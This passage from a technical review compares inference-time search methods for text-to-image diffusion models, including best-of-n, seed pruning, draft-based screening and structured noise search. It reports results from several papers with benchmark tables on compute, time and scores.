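With search, PixArt-Σ beat FLUX on the Gemini judge's score and the aesthetic score and tied on the other two metrics, using about a tenth of the compute. The judge's score, where PixArt-Σ led by 1.3 points, is the best evidence because it is the only metric in the table that the search didn't use. Ma and colleagues describe the compute ratios as approximate. FLUX was also run without search. At 2.59 times the compute, it could have chosen between two of its own images.

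The advantage disappears when the small generator is too weak. On ImageNet, SiT-L with search beat the larger SiT-XL without search at low compute budgets, but the smallest model, SiT-B, gained too little from search to match the larger models. The success formula may explain this, because a generator that is ten times less likely to produce a good image needs about ten times as many seeds, which can cancel the compute saved on each image.

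Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report GenEval results and running times in *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*. Each best-of-n result used ImageReward to select an image, with a compute budget equal to generating 20 images.

| Generator | Parameters | GenEval, one image | Time | GenEval, best-of-n | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | 0.617 | 1.7 s | 0.705 | 34.1 s |
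| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.652 | 9.8 s | 0.710 | 196.5 s |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 0.769 | 11.2 s | not reported | – |

Stable Diffusion 3 with selection beat a single FLUX image but took more than three times as long. A single Qwen-Image image beat both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with selection, and took a third of the time that Stable Diffusion 3 needed. On this benchmark, switching to a better generator was a faster way to improve accuracy than selection. The main remaining advantage of a small generator is that it can run on a graphics card without enough memory for a 20-billion-parameter model.

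Selection in these results also falls far short of the simple formula. If every GenEval prompt had the same 61.7% chance of success with Stable Diffusion 3, a set of 20 images would almost always contain a correct one, yet the score after selection was only 0.705. Either some prompts almost never succeed, or ImageReward often ranks a wrong image above a correct one. Measuring pass@20 on the same images would distinguish between these explanations.

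Dai and colleagues also report best-of-n results for FLUX on T2I-CompBench. Of the five scores that can be compared with those of Ma and colleagues, four are identical to four decimal places and the fifth differs by one digit, so these results are probably not an independent replication.

### Returns in seconds

Comparing methods by NFE can mislead when some call the verifier more often than others. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand et al., 2026) instead gave each method up to 300 seconds per prompt, including generation, scoring and moving data. It tested FLUX.1-dev and two sizes of Wan2.1, a model family better known for video. At equal NFE, a method that scores partial images during denoising slightly beat best-of-n on the smaller Wan model. But best-of-n beat this method and two other search methods on all three generators when given equal time, because it calls the verifier only once per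 finished image.

The larger model again reached a similar score in less time. With a faster variant of best-of-n, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 took 300 seconds to reach about the same score on GenAI-Bench, a set of compositional prompts, as the 14-billion-parameter version reached in 120 to 150 seconds.

Rawal and colleagues also found a practical limit to the benefit of a large n. They asked a vision-language model to score each image from 1 to 10, and on more than 80% of prompts several images tied for the top score. On about 30% of prompts, at least 20 images shared the top score. The final choice is then effectively random, and more candidates mainly add to the tie. Comparing images in pairs can break ties but takes more verifier calls.

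For one-step generators, scoring can take longer than generation. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) timed SANA-Sprint with a standard vision-language verifier. The time grew linearly, from 277 milliseconds for one candidate to 1,108 for four and 1,662 for six. With a verifier that takes the generator's latent directly as input, each additional candidate took about 138 milliseconds, so about half the original time went into decoding the latent and re-encoding the image for the verifier.

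These studies date from 2026, but their best-of-n tests used older generators, such as FLUX.1-dev from 2024. The gains may be smaller for newer generators that already get most prompts right. Some gain may remain, though, since other search methods raised Qwen-Image's GenEval score from 0.769 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in tests by Dai and colleagues.

Budgets of 64 or 96 images are also far from ordinary use. At the speed that Dai and colleagues measured for FLUX, 2,880 NFE would take more than nine minutes per prompt on one processor. Bucciarelli and colleagues remark that commercial services often return only a few images, such as up to four, but they cite no company documentation. Their remark also leaves open whether any service generates extra candidates and shows only the best. When a service returns four images, the user makes the selection. If a prompt succeeds once in ten attempts,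 a user who can recognize a correct image will find one among the four 34% of the time.

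## Cheaper ways to screen candidate seeds

Best-of-n runs the generator in full for every seed but keeps only one image. Roughly judging each seed early lets the same compute cover more seeds, but it may discard the one that would have produced the best image. A shortcut's usefulness therefore depends on how well its early ranking agrees with the ranking of the finished images.

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are two common measures of how well two rankings agree. Kendall's τ is the share of candidate pairs that the rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and a value of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks.

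### Dropping weak seeds part-way through

The network's estimate of the clean latent, x̂₀, is available at every denoising step. Early estimates are blurry because they average over many images that could still result, but they show the coarse layout. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, decode these estimates and score them with an ordinary reward model. With a budget equal to N full runs, their default schedule is:

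1. Start 2N seeds and run each for a quarter of the steps.
2. Score the estimates and keep the best N.
3. Run these to the halfway point, score them again and keep the best N/2.
4. Finish the remaining runs and return the image with the highest score.

The method's total compute is 2N × ¼ + N × ¼ + N/2 × ½ = N full runs, so it screens twice as many seeds as best-of-n with the same NFE.

For example, 64 full runs of 30 steps take 1,920 NFE. A quarter of 30 is not a whole number, but pruning after steps 8 and 14 gives exactly the same total:

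| Steps | Seeds running | NFE | Verifier calls at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 128 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 9–14 | 64 | 384 | 64 |
| 15–30 | 32 | 512 | 32 |
| Total | – | 1,920 | 224 |

If scores are normally distributed and pruning never drops the best seed, going from 64 to 128 seeds raises the expected best score from 2.34 to about 2.59 standard deviations above the mean. With a budget of four runs, going from four seeds to eight raises it from 1.03 to 1.42. The possible gain is therefore larger at small budgets, but the loss from pruning mistakes can be larger too. When Guimarães and Perona compared their method with a best-of-n search that finished all 2N seeds, that loss shrank as N grew.

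They tested the method with a budget of four full runs and ImageReward as the verifier. People also judged whether each image matched its prompt.

| Generator | GenEval: one image | GenEval: best-of-4 | GenEval: pruning | People: one image | People: best-of-4 | People: pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.434 | 0.542 | 0.574 | 43.1% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| SDXL | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.645 | 53.1% | 68.2% | 71.3% |
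| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.713 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 78.7% | 83.1% | 84.1% |

Pruning helped the two older generators on both measures, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it only tied with best-of-n on GenEval. Each human evaluation covers 553 images and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so none of the three gaps over best-of-n is conclusive on its own, though all favour pruning. Guimarães and Perona also searched for better schedules by replaying saved scores. They didn't need to run the generator again because the sampler is deterministic, but the best schedules hardly improved on the default.

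#### Reward models for unfinished images

Ordinary reward models are trained on finished images, so they may misjudge blurry estimates. In *TTSnap*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) retrain these models to predict the finished image's score from an earlier estimate. They generated eight images for each of 5,000 prompts with FLUX.1-dev and saved the estimate at each of the 20 steps. The training target for every estimate was the original reward model's score for the finished image. They trained first on the nearly clean estimates from step 15, then moved back one step at a time to step 1, saving a separate copy of the model for each step. This took two hours on four A100 processors for each reward model.

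On 200 new prompts with 80 images each, retraining raised Kendall's τ between early and final rankings for ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. The researchers then compared the methods at equal compute, including decoding and scoring. Their largest budget, 4,000 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), is enough for about 400 network passes, or 20 full images. These are the ImageReward scores of the selected images:

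| Method | 1,000 TFLOPs | 2,000 TFLOPs | 4,000 TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.315 | 1.427 | 1.501 |
| Pruning with the ordinary reward model | 1.348 | 1.454 | 1.525 |
| Pruning with the retrained reward model | 1.386 | 1.504 | 1.566 |

Pruning matched best-of-n with half the compute when used with the retrained model, but gained much less with the ordinary model. The same reward model selected and scored the images, so these results don't show that people would prefer them.

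Yu and colleagues also varied the number of pruning stages. With PickScore, three stages worked best, at steps 3, 7 and 12 of 20. Further stages added verifier calls and chances to drop a good seed. The benefit depends on variety among the candidates. The researchers used a technique that makes images for the same prompt differ more, and without it the scores rose more slowly with compute.

Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to CLIP in *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*. They retrained its image encoder on 50,000 noisy latents from SDXL and called the result NoisyCLIP. It separated the best image from the others by step 20, while ordinary CLIP took until step 40. Stopping the weaker candidates early halved the compute and kept 98% of the performance of ordinary CLIP on finished images.

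### The cost of verification

Pruning and best-of-n have equal NFE in the 30-step example, but pruning calls the verifier 224 times instead of 64. If one check, including decoding, takes as long as v denoising steps, the total time is 1,920 + 64v steps for best-of-n and 1,920 + 224v steps for pruning.

With v = 10, pruning takes 63% longer than best-of-n, so to finish in the same time it would have to start with about 79 seeds instead of 128. With v = 20, it could start with only 64, which is no more than best-of-n examines, and it could discard the best one.

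A small reward model keeps v low. The project page of *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* gives timings with ImageReward on one H200 processor. At a budget of four full runs, pruning took 13% longer than best-of-n on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% longer on SDXL and 5% longer on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The relative overhead is smaller for larger generators because each of their denoising steps takes longer. Pruning also needs more memory because it starts with a larger pool of seeds. On SDXL, peak memory use rose from 8.3 to 13.3 GiB.

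Large vision-language models are much slower. Rawal and colleagues note that one call often takes more compute than a denoising step, which helps explain why best-of-n won their equal-time tests. They also compared verifiers with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters from the same family, using 100 prompts and equal time limits. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the best results because the smallest was too inaccurate and the largest was so slow that the search covered too few candidates.

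### Quick drafts

Flash-BoN, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, avoids repeated checks by making a cheap draft from every seed and finishing only the best one. Three shortcuts make the drafts cheap:

- **Early stopping** leaves out the last denoising steps.
- **Layer skipping** passes data straight past some of the network's layers.
- **Activation proxies** estimate a layer's output from its values at earlier steps, using a second-order Taylor expansion, so the layer doesn't have to run at every step.

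An automatic search, run once for each generator, takes two to four hours to find the best combination of settings. It looks for the fastest drafts that still resemble the full-quality images on 120 test prompts. For FLUX.1-dev, the chosen draft runs for 48 steps, skips layers 40 to 44 after the first 11 steps and does the full computation only at every third step. Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from reducing the computation per step, not from stopping early.

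Selection has several rounds because individual scores often tie. A vision-language model first scores every draft from 1 to 10, and the better half advances. The model then compares neighbours in the ranking, and half of those advance. In the last round, it compares every remaining pair. The full network then resumes generation from the winner's saved latent.

The search for settings uses visual similarity to check the drafts, so the verifier may not rank them as it would rank the finished images. Poor settings can make Flash-BoN worse than best-of-n, as randomly chosen ones did on both generators tested. Settings tuned for FLUX.1-dev brought almost no gain over best-of-n when used on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1.

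Flash-BoN, with settings tuned for each generator, beat best-of-n when given the same amount of time. Its GenEval score, averaged over time limits up to 300 seconds, was 0.47 on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 0.42 for best-of-n. The scores were 0.49 and 0.42 on the large Wan model, and 0.45 and 0.43 on the small one.

Both lower-compute drafts and better selection contribute to these gains. On GenAI-Bench, drafts alone raised FLUX's average from 0.594 to 0.664, and the extra selection rounds raised it to 0.680. The small Wan model gained much less, and about two-thirds of its gain came from the selection rounds. The advantage was largest for prompts about spatial relations and comparisons, and smaller for counting and attributes, where drafts may not show enough detail.

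### Scoring without decoding

A one-step generator has no later steps to skip, but much of the time goes into decoding each latent and re-encoding the image with CLIP for the verifier. Bucciarelli and colleagues developed VHS (Verifier on Hidden States) to avoid both. It feeds the output of layer 7 inside SANA-Sprint through a small connecting network to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Rejected candidates skip the generator's remaining layers and the decoder.

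The researchers first trained VHS's connecting network to match hidden states with captions. They then fine-tuned this network and the language model on 118,000 generated images that GenEval's automatic evaluator had marked as correct or incorrect.

Generating and scoring one candidate took 102 milliseconds with VHS, 63% less than the 277 milliseconds with the CLIP-based verifier. The percentage saving for a whole search is smaller, presumably because the winning image still has to be finished and decoded. Best-of-2 took 363 milliseconds instead of 554, and best-of-6 took 767 instead of 1,662.

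At equal wall-clock time, VHS improved GenEval scores over the CLIP-based verifier by 3.1% in the best-of-2 setting, 1.7% in best-of-4 and 0.5% in best-of-6. The gain shrank even though, based on the reported timings, a search with VHS could generate and score about 14 candidates in the time a search with the CLIP-based verifier needs for six. The remaining errors may come from the verifier itself, or from prompts that SANA-Sprint almost never gets right.

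Both verifiers were trained the same way, so the comparison between them is fair. But GenEval's evaluator produced the training labels for both, so GenEval is not an independent test of either one. VHS works only with the generator whose hidden states it was trained on.

### Ranking noises with a cheaper generator

Many large generators have a distilled version that accepts the same starting noise. If the distilled version could rank the noises reliably, the large one would only need to generate from the winner. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this on three pairs: FLUX-schnell with FLUX.1-dev, and the Turbo versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL with their originals. For each of 100 prompts, it generated images from the same 32 noises with both models in a pair and compared the rankings.

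The rankings agreed to varying degrees on simple image statistics but hardly at all on content. Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.10 to 0.80 for eight statistics such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, but was at most 0.12 for CLIP similarity, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Giving the distilled FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 models four steps instead of one helped little, and ρ for these three scores stayed below 0.16. A distilled model learns to make good pictures in few steps, and they don't have to match what the original model makes from the same noise.

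A correlation of 0.12 is too low for ordinary seed selection. Taking the top-ranked of 64 noises would improve the final score by about 0.28 standard deviations, according to the earlier formula for an imperfect verifier. This would require 114 NFE with a one-step draft model and a 50-step generator. Choosing the better of two full images would improve the score by 0.56 standard deviations and require 100 NFE.

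ProxySearch uses a distilled model only to compare image statistics. The user gives a prompt and a numerical target, such as a certain brightness and contrast. The distilled model makes a one-step image from each of 64 noises, and the large generator then uses the eight noises whose images were closest to the target. A semantic verifier, such as PickScore, picks the best of the eight finished images. With FLUX, this takes 464 function evaluations (NFE), compared with 400 for an ordinary best-of-8 search.

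With that 16% increase, the selected images were 21–23% closer to the target, with no detectable loss on the semantic score. Measured time rose by more than 16% because each one-step image also needs decoding. In small tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL, the images were also closer to the target, but GenEval scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Selecting from 64 full FLUX images scored on both criteria gave results even closer to the target, but used 6.9 times the NFE of ProxySearch.

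Scoring the noise itself takes even less compute. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) trains a network to predict the preference score from the prompt and the starting noise, so only the top-ranked noise goes through the generator. Kim and Lee's results give some reason for caution, because their predictor, which used only the raw noise, recovered part of one generator's brightness ranking but worked poorly for other generators.

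### Early selection in image editing

Editing models change an existing picture according to an instruction, such as "change the pendant to a purse". Some seeds also damage parts of the picture that should stay the same. A method can detect this damage early, without a reward model, by comparing against the original picture.

ELECT, from Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Early Timestep Zero-Shot Candidate Selection for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, runs all the seeds part of the way. For each seed, it compares the network's predictions with and without the instruction. Large differences show where the edit will happen, and averaging them over the seeds gives a map M with values from 0 to 1. The background inconsistency score then weights the change at each position:

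(1 − M²) · |x̂₀ − x_source|

x_source is the latent of the original picture. ELECT adds up these values, keeps the seed with the lowest total and finishes only that one. If eight seeds stop after 40% of the steps, the search takes the equivalent of 8 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.8 full runs instead of eight. In tests, ELECT reduced NFE by 41% on average and by up to 61%, with results as good as or better than those from selecting after full runs. A weakness of the formula is that it gives a perfect score to a seed that leaves the picture unchanged.

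*Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (Yu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriLatent, a later method that also checks that an edit is taking place. After 6 of 28 steps, it compares each part of the estimated latent with the original and marks the parts that differ strongly. The marked area is overlaid on the original picture, and a vision-language model scores whether it fits the instruction. The model sometimes gave high scores when nothing was marked, so VeriLatent sets those scores to zero. The search ends once enough candidates pass, which saves compute on easy edits. VeriLatent then finishes the remaining candidates, and a vision-language model chooses among them.

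VeriLatent used about 5.5 to 6 times fewer function evaluations (NFE) than best-of-n. That figure excludes the vision-language model that judges every candidate, so the reduction in running time is probably smaller. VeriLatent also tries reworded instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the wording rather than the noise.

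## Search algorithms beyond independent sampling

Best-of-n draws each starting noise independently, whereas search algorithms use the scores of earlier noises to decide which to try next. This can help only if good noises lie near each other or share a feature the search can detect.

### Zero-order search

Zero-order search climbs from one noise to a better one nearby. Ma and colleagues use these steps:

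1. Draw a random starting noise, called the pivot.
2. Make N neighbours at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
3. Generate an image from each neighbour with a deterministic sampler and score it.
4. Make the neighbour with the highest score the new pivot and return to step 2.

The FLUX.1-dev experiments used two neighbours per round, so a budget of 2,880 NFE (96 images) allows about 48 rounds. In the ImageNet tests, using more than four neighbours added little. Short steps made the search slightly less efficient. Long steps raised the verifier's score fastest, but the images became less varied, and FID began to worsen after about 1,000 NFE.

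#### Neighbours that are still Gaussian

The obvious way to make a neighbour is to add a small random array to the pivot. In thousands of dimensions the added array is almost always nearly perpendicular to the pivot, so each addition makes the noise longer, and after many rounds it no longer resembles anything from training. Shrinking the pivot first prevents this:

ε′ = τ · ε + √(1 − τ²) · z

Here z is a fresh Gaussian draw and τ is between 0 and 1. If ε is standard Gaussian noise, each entry of ε′ has variance τ² + (1 − τ²) = 1, so ε′ is standard Gaussian noise too. The correlation between ε and ε′ is τ, so they are very similar at τ = 0.95 and independent at τ = 0.

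Dai and colleagues use a variant that keeps the length exactly constant. They remove z's component along ε, rescale the remainder to the length of ε, and mix the result with ε using the same weights. With either formula, the final result of a search is not a typical Gaussian draw, because the search repeatedly picks candidates for their high scores.

#### When a local search should win

A simple model shows how much a local search could gain. Suppose the score is a linear function of the noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the pivot's score is s, the better of two neighbours has an expected score of

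τ · s + 0.56 · √(1 − τ²)

With τ = 0.95, local search has an expected score of 3.2 after 48 rounds, compared with about 2.5 for the best of 96 independent draws, which uses the same number of images. Local search should therefore beat best-of-n if scores change smoothly across the noise space. But scores may not change smoothly, since a small change in the noise can add a fifth coin to a picture that needs four.

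### Searching during denoising

The starting noise is not the only thing a search can vary. Search over paths, also from Ma and colleagues, changes partly denoised images:

1. Draw N starting noises and denoise each one part of the way.
2. Add M different draws of fresh noise to each partial image, which returns it to a higher noise level.
3. Denoise all N × M versions to a slightly lower noise level than before, score their clean estimates and keep the best N.
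4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

In the default settings, each round adds noise over an interval of 0.78 on the sampler's time scale and removes it over 0.81, so it redoes most of the denoising for a net advance of only 0.03. On ImageNet, the best N increased with the amount of compute.

#### Mixing local and fresh draws

Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, keep the starting noise fixed and search for a good noise draw at each step of a stochastic sampler. Their method is called ε-greedy search, where ε is a probability and not the noise:

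1. Draw a random noise as the pivot for this denoising step.
2. Make N candidates. Each is a fresh Gaussian draw with probability ε, and otherwise a neighbour of the pivot.
3. Score the clean estimate that each candidate leads to, and make the best candidate the new pivot.
4. After K rounds, use the pivot in the denoising step and move on to the next step.

Setting ε to 0 gives a version of zero-order search that runs at every step. The best value of ε was about 0.4. Fresh draws let the search leave a poor neighbourhood, and local moves then refine what it finds. At the highest noise levels, the best candidate in every round was a fresh draw. At intermediate levels, it was a fresh draw in early rounds and a neighbour in later ones. Ramesh and Mardani therefore tried running 20 rounds only at intermediate levels and one round elsewhere. This more than halved the NFE and changed the scores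 by at most 0.04.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the CLIP similarity between image and prompt as the verifier, the average score was 0.246 without search, 0.267 for best-of-4, 0.269 for zero-order search at every step and 0.297 for ε-greedy search. But the last two methods scored 80 candidates at every step, which takes 20 times as much compute as best-of-4. If CLIP scores are normally distributed, the results for one image and for best-of-4 imply that best-of-80 would also reach about 0.297. The experiment therefore shows that ε-greedy search clearly beats zero-order search, which is purely local, but not that it beats independent sampling with the same compute.

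For image brightness, ε-greedy search reached 0.71, while the same calculation predicts about 0.57 for best-of-80. But the brightness verifier doesn't use the prompt, and with large steps the search sometimes returned a plain white image. The search's neighbouring noise vectors also become too long, because Ramesh and Mardani add a random step without shrinking the pivot. At their chosen step size, 20 local moves in a row would lengthen the noise by about 14%, whereas the length of ordinary draws for this generator varies by only about 0.5%.

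#### Tree search and backtracking

Denoising with a stochastic sampler can be viewed as a tree where each possible noise draw is a branch and each finished image is a leaf. Monte Carlo tree search fixes a few candidate draws for every step, completes many random paths to the end and follows the branches that led to high scores. Because it scores finished images, it can find a draw that looks poor at first but leads to a good result. However, its NFE grows with the square of the number of denoising steps. In Ramesh and Mardani's ImageNet test, it took 3,888 NFE per image, compared with 1,440 for ε-greedy search, and achieved slightly lower classifier confidence in the requested class (0.967 against 0.989).

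*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses depth-first search, which follows one path and backtracks when it goes wrong. The method denoises a single image and scores the current estimate of the clean image along the way. If the score falls below the threshold for that noise level, the method adds noise to return to an earlier level and tries again. A cap on the number of returns limits the compute.

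The researchers tested depth-first search on SSD-1B, a compressed version of SDXL, with 300 prompts from each of five T2I-CompBench categories. It matched or beat best-of-n with up to half the compute, partly because it used little compute on easy prompts. When the researchers sorted the colour prompts into four groups by difficulty, the search automatically used more compute on the harder groups.

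Two features of the test favour the new method. The search used T2I-CompBench's own scorers, BLIP and UniDet, as verifiers, so there was no held-out metric. Best-of-n generated a fixed number of images per prompt. A version that stopped at the first image above a threshold would also use less compute on easy prompts, without any backtracking.

Unlike all these methods, particle resampling denoises a group of images together and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. It needs a stochastic sampler, because a deterministic one would turn all copies of an image into the same picture.

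### Evolutionary search in the low frequencies

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects the best and creates new candidates by varying them. Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, apply this idea to the low frequencies of the starting noise, which earlier experiments had linked to layout. Their method, SES, works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting noise and use a wavelet transform to split it into coarse values, which vary slowly across the picture, and fine detail. Keep the fine detail fixed.
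2. Draw 10 new sets of coarse values from a Gaussian distribution, combine each with the fixed detail, and generate and score the images.
3. Take the five best sets found so far, and set the mean and variance of the Gaussian distribution to theirs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then draw the final coarse values from the fitted distribution.

The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a distribution to the best candidates. With the default wavelet setting, SES varies one in every 256 numbers, which reduces the search for SDXL at 1,024 pixels from 65,536 numbers to 256.

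#### Why low frequencies have more effect

Ye and colleagues derive a prediction for how strongly a small change in the starting noise affects the final latent. During generation, the array is roughly a·(image) + s·(noise), where a rises from 0 to 1 and s falls from 1 to 0. They treat the network as an ideal filter that works on each frequency separately. At frequency ω, the ratio of image power to noise power is

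a² · P(ω) / s²

where P(ω) is the average power of real latents at that frequency. While the ratio is below 1, the filter treats what it sees as noise, and the change shrinks in proportion to s. Once the ratio is above 1, the filter treats it as part of the image, and the change grows in proportion to a. The switch happens when s/a = √P(ω). Multiplying the shrinkage before the switch by the growth after it gives a total gain of

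G(ω) = s/a (at the switch) = √P(ω)

A change in the noise therefore has the most effect at frequencies where real images have the most power. In SDXL's latents, power falls roughly as ω^−1.29, where ω is frequency, so the effect should fall as ω^−0.65. A change at ten times the frequency would have less than a quarter of the effect. Ye and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts by making equal-sized changes in eight frequency bands. The effect declined steadily from the lowest band to the highest and stayed close to the predicted curve. The derivation is an approximation because real networks don't treat each frequency separately.

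#### Which part of the method helps

The ablations show whether the gain comes from the low frequencies or from the evolutionary search. All of them used SDXL and the LAION aesthetic score, with 200 images per prompt:

| What the search varies | How it chooses candidates | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one image) | – | 5.22 |
| All frequencies | Independent draws (best-of-n) | 6.35 |
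| All frequencies | Cross-entropy method | 5.96 |
| High frequencies | Cross-entropy method | 5.84 |
| Random subspace of the same size | Cross-entropy method | 5.66 |
| Low frequencies | Independent draws | 6.28 |
| Low frequencies | Cross-entropy method | 6.49 |

The first two rows come from the main experiment, which also gave 6.55 for the full method, so differences below about 0.1 may be chance. Independent draws of the low frequencies alone achieved 94% of the gain from best-of-n, which is further evidence that these frequencies determine most of what the aesthetic predictor rewards. But neither part of SES beat best-of-n alone. The cross-entropy method did much worse than independent draws when it searched all frequencies, probably because five good examples give very little information about which of 65,536 numbers matter. Five examples are enough to help when the search covers only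 256 numbers.

SES starts with exact Gaussian noise but drifts from it as the mean moves and the variance shrinks. This drift would be hard to detect from the length of the noise vector, because even setting all 256 coarse values to zero would change the squared length by only about 0.4%.

#### Cheaper scores

SES can also rank candidates using quick drafts of their images. For SDXL, Ye and colleagues made the drafts with a four-step latent consistency model (LCM), a type of distilled generator, and cut evaluation time by about 85%. SES still beat the other methods when they all used LCM drafts. On FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, SES with 10-step drafts beat best-of-n, zero-order search and search over paths, even though those methods scored full 50-step images.

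The SDXL result seems to conflict with Kim and Lee's finding that distilled generators rank noises poorly by content. One possible reason is that an LCM learns to jump to the end of its teacher's path from a given noise, while the Turbo models' training puts more weight on realistic output. SES also averages over several good candidates, so it can tolerate some ranking errors.

### Estimating an uphill direction

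Zero-order search keeps the best neighbour and discards the other scores. Zeroth-order optimization uses those scores too, to estimate a gradient without backpropagating through the generator or the verifier.

RTS, the method that Dai and colleagues propose, alternates between estimating a direction and following it:

1. Draw a base noise, make neighbours of the same length in random directions, and score the images.
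2. Add up the directions, weighting each by its neighbour's score minus the base noise's score. The sum is an estimate of the uphill direction.
3. Make new neighbours of the base noise by mixing the earlier random directions with the estimated one, and score these too.
4. If the best new neighbour beats the base noise, make it the new base. Otherwise draw a fresh base noise.

The fresh draw in step 4 serves the same purpose as the fresh draws in ε-greedy search. The published formula also divides the weights by the sum of all the scores. That sum can be negative with a verifier such as ImageReward, which would reverse the direction, so the formula needs positive scores.

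RTS searches only the starting noise with a deterministic sampler, but with a stochastic one it also searches the noise at a few later steps. To choose those steps, it records the latent at every step of one run, projects the path onto the three directions in which it varies most, and picks the points where the path bends most sharply. These points are mostly in the middle of denoising, which is also where Ramesh and Mardani found that local search helped.

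Compared with generating one image without search, RTS raised GenEval scores by 20.7% on Stable Diffusion 3 (to about 0.74), 15.6% on FLUX.1-dev (to about 0.75) and 12.2% on Qwen-Image (to about 0.86). Best-of-n reached 0.705 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.710 on FLUX.

### Comparing search with best-of-n

Ma and colleagues found that best-of-n beat both of their more complex algorithms on FLUX.1-dev, but some later papers report that structured search does better. The table shows their main result alongside those of Ye and colleagues. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

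| Generator | Images per prompt | Score | Best-of-n | Zero-order | Paths | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (Ma and colleagues) | 96 | Gemini judge | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev (Ye and colleagues) | 200 | ImageReward | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| SDXL (Ye and colleagues) | 200 | ImageReward | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-Image (Ye and colleagues) | 200 | PickScore | 23.16 | 23.01 | 22.72 | 23.45 |

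In both studies, best-of-n beat zero-order search and search over paths. This held on all three generators, with different verifiers, prompts and budgets. Ma and colleagues' result in the table used three verifiers together, but best-of-n also had the highest Gemini score when they searched with ImageReward, CLIPScore or the aesthetic predictor alone. The gaps were small (0.1 to 1.3 points out of 100), and the study gives no error bars for them.

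Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the two algorithms searching locally. Best-of-n samples the whole noise space and quickly finds whatever the verifier rewards, including its biases, while a local search has to improve a mediocre starting point. Verifier bias can't be the whole reason, because best-of-n also scored higher with the Gemini judge, which the search didn't use. The linear model predicts that small steps should do better with this budget, so either the scores change too irregularly from one noise to the next or the step size was badly chosen.

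One advantage of local search in Ma and colleagues' ImageNet tests was that it kept the images as a group more varied, because each run stayed near its own random starting point. They therefore used zero-order search to get a low FID and best-of-n to get a high Inception Score. DrawBench and GenEval score each image separately, so variety does not raise the score.

#### Where the later gains come from

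The papers that favour structured search mostly test different algorithms, and they don't all compare them on equal terms. Ramesh and Mardani gave best-of-n a twentieth of the compute. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's own scorers as verifiers. Ye and colleagues gave every method the same number of scored images, but the table reports the score that each search was optimizing, which a better optimizer should raise whether or not the pictures improve. Ye and colleagues also checked the results with reward models that the search hadn't used, and SES generally scored highest on those too.

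The advantage of SES over best-of-n varies. On FLUX, best-of-n with 200 images raised ImageReward from 1.02 to 1.67, and SES raised it to 1.79. If the scores were normally distributed, best-of-n would need about 1,000 images to match SES. On SDXL with CLIPScore as the target, best-of-n scored 43.30 and SES scored 43.53, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a longer test on SDXL, the aesthetic score from SES was still rising at 1,000 images per prompt, while best-of-n had largely levelled off after 200.

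Dai and colleagues' GenEval results are stronger evidence of better images, since RTS doesn't use the benchmark's detector during the search. The gain is also clear on Qwen-Image, a newer and stronger generator. But RTS combines several changes, including an estimated direction, fresh restarts and, with stochastic samplers, a search of later noise, so the overall gain doesn't show how much of it comes from a better starting noise.

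Running time can also change the ranking. Unlike best-of-n, these searches can't run fully in parallel, because each round must wait for the scores from the previous one. SES needs 20 rounds of 10 to generate 200 images, and zero-order search with two neighbours needs about 48 rounds to generate 96. Rawal and colleagues found that best-of-n beat three other search methods when each had the same amount of time. A structured search therefore makes most sense when the budget is a few hundred images per prompt and there are few processors.

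SES can also search for images that meet a target ordinary images rarely meet. Ye and colleagues asked a vision-language model to score images as a photographer, an artist, a researcher or a designer would, with detailed criteria for each role. The designer's criteria, for example, rewarded empty space for text. SES produced visibly different pictures for each role from the same prompts, but the researchers show these as examples and don't measure the gain over best-of-n.

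### Beam search over image tokens

Search may work better in generators that don't start from noise. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* tested best-of-n and beam search on Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from discrete tokens, starting with a coarse version and adding finer detail. Beam search keeps a few partial pictures, extends each in several ways, scores the results and continues with the best.

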